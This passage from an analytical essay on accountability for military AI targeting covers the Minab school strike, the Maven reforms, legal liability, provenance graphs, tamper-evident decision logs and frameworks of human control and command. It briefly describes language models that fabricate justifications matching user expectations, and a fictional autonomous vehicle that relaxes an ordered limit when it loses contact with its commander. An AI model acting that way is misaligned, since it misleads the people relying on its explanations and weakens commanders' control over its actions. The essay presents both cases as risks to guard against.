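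After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building's use is military or civilian. Planners also use more open-source intelligence, and CENTCOM has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

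These changes address the right problem, because business listings and recent commercial images are not based on the DIA's entry. Nobody has published how often the new warnings are correct, how many of them staff see in a day, or what happens when an officer overrules one.

Maven also cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases, and adding more software within Maven would not change that. Suppose Maven warns an analyst in 2027 that a depot has become a clinic, and the analyst drops it from that week's list. Unless someone also changes the official entry, the database will still list the clinic as a depot for every other system that uses it and for the planners of the next campaign. The same thing happened to the 2019 note, which was correct but had been entered by an analyst in a tool that could not change the official record.

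Barring Maven from rewriting those records by itself is reasonable, because a false correction could remove protection from a real hospital. But then a person must receive each warning and be responsible for resolving it in the official database. The published accounts of the reforms do not identify such a person.

### Unlawful, but a crime?

Just Security separates whether the strike broke the law of armed conflict from whether anyone committed a war crime. On the first question, the strike hit a civilian object, which on its face violates the principle of distinction. The United States considers an attack lawful if those responsible reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military, so its defence depends on whether that belief was reasonable. This would be difficult to show because the building was fixed and its new use was visible in unclassified satellite images. The failure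 to verify the target would also breach the duty to take precautions, even if everyone involved sincerely believed it was military.

American doctrine places a military lawyer at every level of the targeting process, but a lawyer who received the DIA's classification would also have approved the target. Just Security therefore considers the failure systemic. Human Rights Watch, responding to the preliminary findings in March, called the strike a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

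A war crime is harder to establish, because an honest error based on an old entry lacks the intent that the Rome Statute requires. Just Security also doubts that command responsibility would apply, but it uses a test of conscious disregard, which the statute reserves for civilian superiors. The stricter "should have known" test for military commanders would probably make no difference, since no subordinate seems to have committed the underlying crime.

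The analysis suggests a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code instead. A prosecutor would need to prove only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. This is the most realistic route to a trial, but Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, so it could not be used against a civilian analyst at the DIA or an engineer at Palantir. The court would also still need to connect the missing update to one person.

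In a report published on 17 September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd the same day. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the school building "was the intended point of impact". The mission therefore rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had strayed. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also called the school "clearly identifiable". This means the attackers could have seen that it was a school, but neither finding shows that whoever chose the point of impact knew.

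"Reasonable grounds" is a standard for opening further proceedings, well below the standard of proof at a trial. The mission had no access to Iran and interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which deals mostly with Iran's repression of its own protesters. The investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that further investigation was needed, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The White House dismissed the council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

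The mission has better evidence of where the missiles were aimed, but Just Security is more careful about what the people responsible for the strike knew. CNN's account could reduce the difference between them, because Just Security assumed that nobody in the chain had reason to suspect a school. An officer who dismissed repeated warnings to check old intelligence may have been reckless, which might meet the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard but probably not the Rome Statute's. The prosecutor would need to know which warnings appeared, on whose screen, and what that person did next.

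### Coherence, reconstruction and a name

By the first test, the decision was incoherent before any commander saw it. The commander intended to hit a naval base and the rules protected schools, but the action followed data that were wrong. One part of the American intelligence system had recorded the change of use and another had not. The contradiction was no longer visible by the time the target reached CENTCOM, because everyone there was apparently working from the same DIA entry.

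The second test has a mixed result. Outsiders identified the weapon from fragments and video, traced the building's history through satellite images, and named the dead. The 2019 note also survived, so American investigators could find out what the institution once knew. But nobody outside the government can tell what the approving officer saw, whether vetting took place, how Maven ranked the site, or whether an alert was on the screen. The investigators may have been able to recover all of this, since they interviewed those involved and finished their work within weeks. The obstacle to public scrutiny may therefore be secrecy rather than missing records, and better logs would not remove that secrecy. Just Security argues that the law requires a publicly disclosed investigation, but the rules it cites establish a duty to investigate much more clearly than a duty to publish.

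On the third test, no named person had publicly answered for the decision by late September. Cooper told Congress that the strike and the deaths were correlated, which does not explain who approved the target or why. The official who attributed the delay to failures in "multiple layers" may well be right, but that account again raises the many hands problem. Someone at the DIA was in charge of the entry, someone at CENTCOM built the target from it, and a commander or delegate approved the strike. Each could still be asked what they were required to check and whether they had the time and means to do it.

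### One strike among a thousand

The Minab strike cannot show whether AI makes wrong strikes more or less common. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after planners relied on an outdated map, so this kind of error can happen without AI. One known mistake among about 1,000 targets on the first day also would not mean an error rate of 0.1%. The world learned about Minab because children died in a building that their parents could identify. If a missile had hit an empty warehouse with an equally outdated label, the mistake might never have become known.

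Studies of many strikes can show more about the effects of military AI than a single strike can. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early American use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction, with no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This counts against the promise that such systems protect civilians by default. But the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the places under attack can all change while a new system comes into use, so the increase alone does not show that the software caused the harm. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know which strikes involved AI and what information the staff who approved them saw.

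## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* argues that the principles are not quite enough to put responsible AI into practice. A programmer cannot tell from the word "traceable", for example, which data to save.

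An investigator who was not there would need at least the nine fields below to reconstruct a decision. The entries describe Building 41, the fictional warehouse from the earlier example of double counting, in which an analyst reported military activity and a partner service repeated the report.

| Field | Entry for Building 41 |
|---|---|
| Source data, with dates | Drone film 2 and Report 7 (both 4 March 2023); partner's Report 3 (20 April 2023); database entry, coordinates corrected 12 June 2026 |
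| Model and version | Fusion software 4.2, settings file 18 |
| Rules in force | Rules of engagement, edition 12; no-strike list of 8 September 2026 |
| Confidence | 0.90 military; no tests on buildings of this kind |
| What the operator saw | Saved screen, 9 September, 10:31: "ammunition store, 0.90", no date |
| Options discarded | A smaller bomb; a 40-minute wait for new drone film |
| Dissent | Captain Roy asked for newer images; Colonel Hale refused at 10:36 |
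| Approval and authority | Colonel Hale, 10:40, under General Abara's delegation of 1 September, which covers strikes with no expected civilian deaths |
| Outcome | Hit at 11:05; the building held grain; two workers died |

Computers can fill in most of this record automatically, but people have to enter the dissent and their reasons for rejecting an option. Those entries are the best evidence of whether the approver had a real choice. In this case, they show that new footage would be available in 40 minutes and that somebody had asked for it.

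Saving the screen matters because what it showed can differ from what the database contains. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes a target that is about to move. The analyst asks the software for new options, and it proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates the estimate of civilian harm. If the log kept only the final estimate, nobody could tell afterwards whether the commander had approved the strike based on the earlier one.

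An army should keep the same record for recommendations its officers reject as for those they accept. Those records would help it estimate how often the software is wrong and how often reviewers notice, the two figures missing from the debate about human review.

### Provenance as a graph

A list of sources does not show how they depend on one another. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general format for this. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance as a graph with three kinds of node:

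- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a film, a report or a database entry.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Assessing a film is an activity.
- An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

Labelled arrows connect the nodes. "Was derived from" links a report to the film behind it, "was associated with" links an activity to the agent responsible, and "acted on behalf of" links a delegate to a principal, who keeps some responsibility for the result. In W3C's notation, the main part of Building 41's history looks like this:

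```
wasDerivedFrom(report7, film2)
wasDerivedFrom(entry41, report7)
wasDerivedFrom(entry41corrected, entry41)
wasDerivedFrom(partnerReport3, report7)
wasDerivedFrom(recommendation41, entry41corrected)
wasDerivedFrom(recommendation41, partnerReport3)
wasGeneratedBy(report7, assessUse, 2023-03-04T15:00:00)
wasAssociatedWith(assessUse, sergeantLind)
wasGeneratedBy(entry41corrected, fixCoordinates, 2026-06-12T09:00:00)
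wasAssociatedWith(fixCoordinates, corporalDunn)
used(approve, recommendation41)
wasAssociatedWith(approve, colonelHale)
actedOnBehalfOf(colonelHale, generalAbara, approve)
```

To find who last confirmed that this building is military, software starts at the recommendation and follows the derivations backwards. A search for the latest assessment of the building's use returns Sergeant Lind, three and a half years before the strike. A search for the latest change would instead return Corporal Dunn, who only corrected the coordinates in June 2026. Colonel Hale's approval does not count as confirmation because it used only the recommendation. The search works only if the army labels "assess use" and "fix coordinates" as different activities. W3C leaves such labels to whoever applies the standard.

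To find other targets that rest on the same report, the software this time starts at Report 7 and follows the derivations forwards. Suppose it finds Buildings 17 and 63. Building 17 is also supported by an intercepted radio message that would be enough by itself, but Building 63 has only the partner's report. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) describes software that makes this distinction by working out which sources and agents each conclusion needs. When an analyst refutes a source, the software carries the change through the graph. The researchers demonstrated it on a simplified, fictional intelligence exercise. In this case, once Lind's report proves wrong, Building 17 still has some support and Building 63 has none, so a commander could suspend the strike on Building 63 before anyone else dies.

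The graph also shows that film 2 was counted twice. Both paths back from the recommendation lead to it, so the correct probability was 0.60, not 0.90.

W3C notes that an activity can use something without the result deriving from it, as when an artist mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. Someone therefore has to decide which inputs the result derives from. If a neural network takes in forty data feeds at once, engineers may be able to say only that the output depends on all forty, and almost every target would then appear to be based on every report.

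### Making changes visible

After a bad strike, somebody may want the record to look different. Engineers cannot make it impossible to alter a file, but they can make alterations visible:

1. When a record is complete, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. Changing a single digit produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another record with the same one.
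2. The software includes that fingerprint in the next record before computing the next fingerprint. In symbols, h₂ = H(record 2, h₁), where H is the hash function. This links the records into a chain.
3. The approving officer signs the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number that only the officer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
4. At regular intervals, the system sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as an inspector or a court.

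If someone later changes Building 41's confidence from 0.90 to 0.99, the record's fingerprint will no longer match the copy in the next record. To hide the change, the forger would have to rebuild every later record and obtain new signatures. An administrator who controls the whole system and its keys might manage that, but the rebuilt records would not match the fingerprints held outside. Investigators can also use the outside copies to detect whether someone has deleted the newest records, which they could not do from the chain alone. The outside body cannot work out a record's contents from its fingerprint, so it learns no secrets.

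These methods protect a record only once it enters the chain. They don't prevent someone from entering false information, which an intact chain would then preserve. If several people share a signing key, the signature also can't identify which of them signed.

### Why the record may be missing

Classification is the most obvious obstacle, but the format can partly handle it. In W3C's example, the graph uses identifiers to refer to documents that only some readers may open. An ally could therefore learn that two reports come from film 2 without seeing the film. Some intelligence services would refuse to share even an identifier, because it reveals that a source exists.

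In a coalition, each partner also keeps its own records. If the partner service had not disclosed that its report repeated Report 7, the graph would show two independent sources, and the search for other targets would have missed Building 63. W3C lets a partner send its part of the graph as a "bundle", a named set of statements with its own provenance, so the recipient can see who vouches for it. The officer at 2.47 am would have needed such a bundle from the ally whose model gave a confidence of 0.94.

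A unit that loses its radio link can keep its own chain of records and join it to the main one later, but meanwhile it may act on a report that headquarters has withdrawn. A weapon that destroys itself on impact also destroys any data it has not transmitted. In *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper's (2025) master's thesis on autonomous weapons in the Dutch army, an interviewee said that if nobody can recover the images, "you've essentially made an uncontrollable system". The thesis also reports an interviewee's suggestion that a second drone should watch the attack.

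An enemy who captures a drone may also capture its log, which records the rules of engagement and the objects the software failed to recognise. Engineers can encrypt each entry with a public key and keep the private key at headquarters, so that the drone can write its log but not read it back. They cannot protect the classifier in the same way, because the drone needs it in a form it can run.

Storage is manageable if the army keeps only some of its video. At an assumed 5 megabits per second, one drone filming around the clock produces 54 gigabytes a day, and 100 drones produce 5.4 terabytes a day. Keeping only the ten minutes of video behind each of 1,000 targets takes 375 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. But somebody has to choose the ten minutes, and video showing that the target was not legitimate may fall outside them.

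Reading the records is harder than storing them. *Aggregation by Provenance Types* (2015) describes a "provenance data deluge" and proposes summarising large graphs by grouping things with similar histories and counting them. Such a summary could show a commander that 300 of the day's targets have no source newer than two years. For a single building, the best display may be one line with the date of the last confirmation. *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies in a Collaborative Hand-off* (2022) examined how analysts took over a colleague's unfinished work in 30-minute sessions. Analysts who were shown a history of when the colleague had looked at things took longer to understand it, were less confident in their conclusions, and gathered less of the relevant information.

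None of this helps with information that never enters the graph, such as the analyst's unlinked 2019 note about the Minab school.

### Two frameworks for oversight

Somebody also has to decide what a system must do and check whether it did so. Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, combine two frameworks for this. The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework is a grid of three layers of control and three periods. Filled in with the Dutch armed forces' existing instruments, it looks roughly like this:

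| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (institutions) | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical (people working with the system) | Rules of engagement | Air controller directs the weapon's release | After-action report |
| Technical (the system itself) | Weapon control settings | Guidance feedback, in some weapons | Battle damage assessment |

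Verdiesen and colleagues apply the grid to an autonomous weapon and find two gaps, both while the weapon is in use. The operator no longer controls individual actions, and no institution oversees the system while it operates. The Dutch targeting process covers part of the second gap, but no independent body monitors it.

The Glassbox Framework, designed for AI in general, is meant to fill these gaps (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, *Governance by Glass-Box*, 2019). In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into norms and then into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. Each step takes the form "X counts as Y in context C". For a mortgage system, using only the personal data that the tax agency already has may count as respecting a customer's privacy. In the observation stage, people or software check whether the system meets the requirements. They can do this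 without looking inside the system, which is useful when a supplier keeps the code secret.

Verdiesen and colleagues apply this to military surveillance drones that have no contact with their operators in flight. Staff check the planned route beforehand and the actual route afterwards. The drone must stay inside its area of operation, keep out of restricted zones and avoid electronic warfare threats. The example is a small simulation, and its rules are the easiest kind to check, because anyone with a map and a flight log can see whether a drone crossed a boundary.

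The captain's orders at the bridge included one rule of that kind and one that is much harder to check. An inspector could check from coordinates alone whether her artillery fired within 500 metres of houses. But the inspector could not use the system's output, "probable launcher", to confirm that the truck was a launcher, because that output is what is in doubt. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that some norms are easy to build into a system but hard to monitor. For example, checking that a bank treats similar applicants alike requires data about many applicants.

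### What the Dutch interviews found

Schipper examined both frameworks in the Dutch army using three policy documents and eleven interviews from April and May 2025. The interviewees were commanders, lawyers, policymakers and AI specialists, including one Ukrainian drone commander. The army was not yet using such weapons operationally, so Schipper could test the frameworks only against procedures and expectations.

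Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but Schipper found no formal trigger for a new review when engineers retrain a model or the army uses it in a different setting. The weapon in the field may therefore differ from the one the lawyers examined, and nobody would know unless the decision record included the version number. Interviewees also doubted rules such as "engage only above a confidence of x", because there is no accepted way to relate a score of 0.95 to the quality of a human identification.

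In targeting, Schipper concludes that the Glassbox works for rules about visible behaviour, such as no-strike areas, time between attacks and complete logging. It is not enough on its own for distinction or proportionality, which depend on whether the system classifies objects reliably. The thesis therefore calls for "opening the black box". Much of what Schipper asks for is realistic testing, calibrated scores and traceable training data, rather than reading the network's inner workings. Like the Glassbox, testing compares inputs with outputs, but testers know the right answer, which an observer of a real mission often does not.

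Logs could help most in after-action review. Dutch soldiers must write a report after every engagement, and a military police officer forwards it to the public prosecutor. Interviewees described human memory as selective, especially when punishment is possible, and hoped to replay missions in a simulator from the logged data. But investigators would need colleagues who can read such data, and suppliers may own it. Schipper recommends that the army own the datasets, model states and mission data.

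The Dutch air strike on Hawija in Iraq in 2015, which killed dozens of civilians, shows how a complete report can mislead. According to an interviewee, the initial report listed civilian harm as "none" instead of "unknown". The imagery for the damage assessment also went missing for a time. A hash chain might have shown when the imagery disappeared, but it would still have verified the "none" entry as authentic. The reporting form should default to "unknown" and require evidence for "none".

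### Reporting incidents

Most software mistakes kill no one, and a unit that reports them could help others avoid a fatal one. In CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) propose a responsible AI officer in military units, modelled on existing safety officers. The officer would spread knowledge about AI, document system flaws and user errors, and report them to a higher authority. They also want routine logs of how units use decision support systems and how well the systems work, and a central, searchable collection of incident reports. They ask the military to consider publishing some of these reports. Other armed forces and civilian users could then avoid the same faults, and a foreign government might be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

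Britain has a partial counterpart to CSET's officer. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), each of the ministry's component organisations has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These senior leaders have the rank to stop a project, but they are far from the operations room where a fault first appears. CSET's officer would be close enough to see the fault but might work for the commander whose unit caused it. An army needs both posts, and the junior officer needs a way to report faults without going through the unit's commander.

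### What happened, and why

A complete log of Building 41 would show that software 4.2 combined two reports and produced 0.90, but not why it gave the partner's report so much weight. Drawing on earlier research, Schipper distinguishes formal traceability (what a system did) from substantive traceability (why it did it).

If the record includes a language model's explanation of its output, an investigator should treat it as evidence of what the officer read, not of how the model reached that output. Probasco and colleagues warn that such models fabricate justifications, which tend to match what the user expects, and that unfaithful explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

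An experiment is more reliable. If the army has kept the exact model, settings and inputs, investigators can remove the partner's report and rerun the calculation. A drop from 0.90 to 0.60 would show that the repeated report had raised the result. The ability to run such experiments is a strong reason to preserve old software versions, although they reveal only the effects of inputs that investigators think to change.

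People's written reasons need similar caution. Colonel Hale might write "time-critical" only because the form requires a reason. If Hale enters it before the strike, at least knowledge of the result cannot have influenced it. Officers may also stop objecting aloud if every objection recorded in the dissent field becomes evidence against a colleague. Schipper's interviewees described the same conflict between honest reporting and loyalty.

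Good records can also create too much trust. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which proposes an unrelated system also called Glassbox, warns that structured, auditable traces may carry more institutional authority than a language model's output alone. Errors in the design then do more harm, although inspectors can find and correct them more easily. A parliamentary committee that receives a record with all nine fields completed may not ask who decided that those fields were sufficient.

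Finally, somebody outside the chain of command must be able to read the record. Verdiesen and colleagues adopt Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a forum that can question the person responsible and pass judgement. A classified log that only the responsible command may open has no such forum. In the Netherlands, the public prosecutor receives the reports, and the defence ministry must stop its own inquiry if the case looks criminal. That is better than leaving everything to the ministry, but the soldiers themselves write the reports. An independent inspector with access to the underlying records, and the right to choose which ones to open, could do more without reading everything. If one record in ten had a serious defect, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. The sample would have to include strikes that nobody has complained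 about.

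## How much should commanders control, and how much may they delegate?

An inspector reviewing a strike needs a standard for how much the commander should have decided in person. One standard, meaningful human control, requires people to understand and influence a system well enough to be responsible for what it does. Another, meaningful human command, requires a commander to set the purpose and the limits, and lets the machine choose how to act within them.

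### Tracking and tracing

Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) summarize the principle as requiring that humans stay in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore be morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required.

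Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, which they adapt from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions.

The first is tracking. A system must respond to the facts that matter morally and to the reasons of the people who design and use it. For a planned attack, the factual half means:

- If children were at the target, the system would report them.
- If no children were there, it would not report any.

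A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. The paper cites a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The database entry for the school in Minab also failed, because it would have read "naval base" whether the building held sailors or pupils. Tracking also requires the system's behaviour to change if the facts give the commander a reason to stop.

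The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That person may have acted long before those effects occur. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when they crash, but responsibility traces back to their decision to drink.

The paper describes how tracing can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. The programmers know the machine's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Tracing fails because no one both understands the machine's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

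Neither condition guarantees good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both, in which case the attack is under meaningful human control and is also a crime that a court can attribute to someone.

### Lavender and the Harpy

Lavender scores people for possible attack, so its ratings need to reflect whether a person is a lawful target now. If a fighter gives his old phone to a cousin, a rating that depends on phone patterns may pass to the cousin. The system as a whole, which includes the analysts, then depends on them to catch the error. Confirming only that the target is a man would not expose it, but independently verifying his identity might.

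Tracing is harder for the analyst who approves the name. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lists Lavender and Maven as decision support systems and explains the difficulty with a hiring case. Herbert, a manager, rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited but opaque program that is biased against Black women. He did not know about the bias, so it seems unfair to blame him. He can explain why he trusted the program but not why it advised rejecting her, and the rejection does not show that he holds racist values.

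An analyst who cannot see what produced a Lavender score is in a similar position. A senior commander who knew the system's error rate and approved its use anyway could meet the tracing condition. An article from the Lieber Institute cites a report that Lavender produced at least 37,000 recommendations in six weeks, or about 880 a day. No commander could assess each of those people, so tracing has to lead to whoever set the threshold and the checks.

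The autonomous case is the Harpy, a loitering munition described in *Bounded Autonomy* by Schraagen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO. The Harpy flies a search pattern over an area. When it finds a radar that meets its preset criteria, it dives into the radar without anyone's approval, destroying both the radar and itself.

The Harpy tracks only the presence of a certain kind of radar, which fits a commander's wish to destroy enemy air defences. It would presumably not detect a family sheltering beside the radar, so the commander has to compensate by choosing the area. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that if a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, planners can give the car a separate lane. Tracing is easier, because an officer can understand what the Harpy does and knows who ordered the launch.

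A person approves every strike that Lavender suggests, but a Harpy could still be under better human control if it is used over a remote area that staff have just checked. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of control.

Critics of autonomous weapons would disagree with this conclusion. Peter Asaro argues that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. The commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the law in that place, whether an enemy could take it over, and whether the staff could switch it off in time, and would need knowledge that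 an order to consider these questions does not provide.

### Two versions of meaningful human command

The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the term in *Meaningful human command*, in response to machines that act too fast for people to follow or too slowly to hold their attention. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide.

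The commander prepares a signed directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down a cyber defence system so that people can examine each decision, or speeding up a months-long undersea patrol. The directive describes the machine, the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It also records the commander's goals, how much risk the commander will accept, who is responsible for each function, the safety procedures, what happens to a damaged machine, and what the machine must log.

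Devitt borrows another rule from medicine. A patient's consent counts for little if the doctor withheld information, and similarly, a commander who saw only the favourable test results cannot be fully responsible for the directive. The directive must also cover inaction. If an uncrewed vessel on a secret patrol passes a stranded boat, someone should have decided beforehand whether it may reveal itself to help.

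Devitt acknowledges a serious weakness in the medical model. Much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because real illnesses rarely follow the scenarios people discussed. She answers that a machine can be confined to a few functions and will not change its mind. This addresses only half of the problem, because events on the battlefield can still depart from the plan.

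Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and Abbass use the same term differently in a 2026 chapter, also called *Meaningful human command*. They base it on mission command, a doctrine in which commanders tell subordinates the aim and the limits and let them choose the means. Mission command goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its philosophy of command.

They object most to the requirement, common in accounts of meaningful human control, that an operator be able to intervene in time. An enemy can jam the link the operator needs to intervene, and waiting for a human gives up the speed the army bought the machine for. (The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".) Under their proposal, assurance comes from the whole unit: certified machines, trained commanders, rehearsed procedures, shared norms, and orders that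 state when to report back. Armies already use this approach to make sure that a platoon out of radio contact behaves properly.

The chapter leaves unclear which person is responsible for checking the machine. A unit can be well trained as a whole while each member assumes that someone else has checked it. According to the chapter, the commander keeps authority and responsibility throughout, but a commander can answer only for safeguards whose results they have seen.

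### When the link fails

Suppose the drone that watches the road for the captain at the bridge loses its radio link. If its design depends on continuous control, it probably stops its mission. According to Cummings's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the American Global Hawk lands itself at an emergency airfield. This is safe, but the captain loses her view of the road.

Under one of Devitt's directives, the drone would follow instructions written for this event. It might film the road for another 20 minutes, stay south of the river, return when its battery fell to 30%, and send its log once the link came back. Devitt expects such orders to be much more detailed than orders to people, who need room to interpret them.

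Under mission command, the captain would tell the drone why she needs the road watched, and it could move to a better position if smoke hid the traffic. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the second, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message fails, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves after learning of it.

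The vehicle was allowed a delay of three minutes on an hour's journey, and its detour took just over four. Any sensible driver would have made the same choice, but the vehicle relaxed its limit because it could not reach its commander, and an armed machine that did so would be dangerous. The captain may not fire within 500 metres of houses. If a drone could relax that rule whenever its link failed, an enemy could remove the rule by jamming the link. Orders to machines must therefore distinguish limits that the machine may relax to achieve its purpose, such as a limit on delay, from limits that it must keep even if the mission fails.

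Kozlovski argues that accounts of tracking overlook cases in which the reasons do not settle what to do. A person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find neither better, without finding them exactly equal. The choice between the vehicle's routes may be like this, since one favours the casualty and another protects the rest of the unit. A program that ranks the routes has to weight these aims, and an engineer may have chosen the weighting months earlier. It was right for the vehicle to present the routes and leave the choice to the commander. Commanders should make choices of this kind before contact is lost.

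### Is a machine a subordinate?

Mission command works with soldiers because they understand why they received an order. A sergeant told to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross will stop defending it once the last refugees have gone. Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish them if they commit a crime. Understanding, refusal and punishment each protect against bad or misunderstood orders.

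Hepworth and colleagues go through the principles of mission command and compare their view with an assessment that Robert Bunker published in 2020.

| Principle | Bunker: does it apply to machines? | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
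| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Acceptance of risk | Yes | Yes |

They reply that a machine need not be like a soldier in every respect. It cannot trust its commander, but the commander can have well-founded confidence in it, and that may be enough for a limited task. The machine needs a working model of the aim and the constraints, but it need not understand them as a human would. Punishing it is unnecessary because the commander remains accountable.

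This is persuasive for the ambulance vehicle, whose aim engineers can express as a destination, a time and a level of exposure, but less so for "protect the refugees". The upgrades from "partly" to "yes" depend heavily on a story in which the authors decided how well the vehicle would perform. The same chapter acknowledges that nobody has yet measured, formalised or even defined what it means for a machine to share an understanding.

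Designers can also build a machine to reject some unlawful orders, for example by checking each target against a no-strike list. But it will reject only those that someone foresaw. If a school is missing from the list, the machine will attack it if ordered to, whereas a soldier who sees children in the yard might refuse.

Calling a machine a "subordinate" also creates a legal risk. A commander who described a drone's attack as a subordinate's initiative would be claiming the weaker responsibility that superiors bear for their troops' crimes, instead of direct responsibility for the decision to use a weapon. Hepworth and colleagues do not want this result, and armies could prevent it by stating that mission command describes how to instruct a machine and does not change who is responsible.

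Familiar language can mislead the troops too. In one of the chapter's examples, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function. The soldiers could easily conclude that it had grown fond of the sergeant, treat it like the platoon's dog, and rely on a loyalty it does not have.

### Five levels of autonomy

The machines compared so far differ widely in how freely they can act. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, sorts them into five levels.

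| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risk | Engagement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Combines data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and validate outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes plans | Holds primary authority but relies on the system | Fewer options considered, early bias | Question the assumptions and the model |
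| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Fixed intervention points and reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spread over the system's life | Built-in ethical limits and lines of accountability |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Strategic oversight, away from the moment of action | Unclear attribution, escalation, loss of command clarity | Institutional control, prior validation, limits in doctrine |

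Annett and Giordano claim that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply when autonomy increases. Lavender and the Harpy fit this claim, because a second-level recommendation system used by hurried analysts can endanger more civilians than a fourth-level weapon whose commander has studied the area.

The table shows engagement becoming harder as autonomy grows, which makes the claim less reassuring than it sounds. At the first level, an officer can look at the drone film again, but at the fifth, "engagement" means testing and doctrine, and nobody can review anything when the weapon acts. Annett and Giordano give no measurements of engagement or risk, so the table is best used as a checklist of what each level requires. They also propose a command model, SYNTHComm, to keep people engaged at every level.

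All five face a danger described in the first part of the essay. If the same data system recommends a strike and then supplies the evidence of its effects, a commander may conclude from the system's consistent picture that the strike succeeded. Commanders therefore need evidence from outside the system, both before and after the attack.

### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen thinks the choice between autonomy and control is a false one. The economist Herbert Simon called human rationality bounded because people reason with simplified models of a world too complex for them. Schraagen describes machine autonomy as bounded in the same way, since it works only within a simplified model of the world and within limits set by people.

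He distinguishes platform autonomy, the machine's ability to select and attack targets after activation, from mission autonomy, the decision about what the machine should do and under which constraints. Despite the name, humans make this second decision, often hundreds of them. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) makes a similar distinction with the example of a guided torpedo, which only carries out the moral decision people made when it left the ship.

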